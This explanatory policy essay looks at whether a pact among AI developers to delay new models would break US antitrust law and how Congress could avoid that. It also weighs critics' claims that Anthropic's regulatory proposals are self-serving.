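American antitrust law makes an agreement among the companies risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay new models would resemble an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually treat severely. Customers who could show harm could sue for three times their losses.

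A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that said competition was making developers reckless would be making a similar argument.

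Antitrust authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pact could likewise delay better safeguards or medical tools along with dangerous systems.

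The antitrust risk depends on what companies do together. Each company can decide on its own to slow down, and rivals can generally lobby together for a law. Courts also tend to be more tolerant of common testing standards, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue.

Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting a specific safety agreement or by ordering the delay itself. If a statute requires every developer to wait 90 days, the companies can comply without making an agreement among themselves. Antitrust law is a serious problem for private coordination, but much less so for a treaty carried out through national law. Since a government that wanted a slower pace could solve the problem fairly easily, antitrust law is a weak reason for it to do nothing.

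### Sincere, self-serving or both

Critics doubt that the companies asking for these rules are acting in the public interest. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on the conservative website Hot Air, argues that the proposed regulation would rely on auditors and institutions with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, expects large developers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

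Le Pogam's objection is fairly weak against a rule that covers only the most capable models, since the rule would not apply to a start-up until it had almost caught up with the leaders. At that point, the rule could protect the leaders. Anthropic would also gain from the tighter limits on Chinese rivals that Amodei has requested alongside limits on American companies.

Anthropic has accepted some commercial setbacks before any law required it to, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than executives' warnings. It lost government business in its dispute over military use, and it has postponed training a model that it will eventually want to sell. But the delay is short and is partly meant to protect the new model's weights from theft, which also benefits the business.

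*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) explains why Anthropic had so far asked mainly for modest measures such as transparency laws and chip controls. It says these were not enough but seemed to be all that was possible at the time. That may well be true, since few politicians were then interested in more. But Anthropic also raised billions of dollars and built its position while asking for rules that cost it little.

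Amodei's motives are probably mixed. DuPont had both commercial and scientific reasons to support limits on CFCs, and the treaty still worked. Legislators can use Amodei's proposals without deciding whether he is sincere. They can have a public agency enforce the waiting period, apply it to Anthropic as strictly as to Google, and bar evaluators from taking money from the companies they inspect. If Anthropic then opposed the bill, its critics would have much better evidence of insincerity than they have now.
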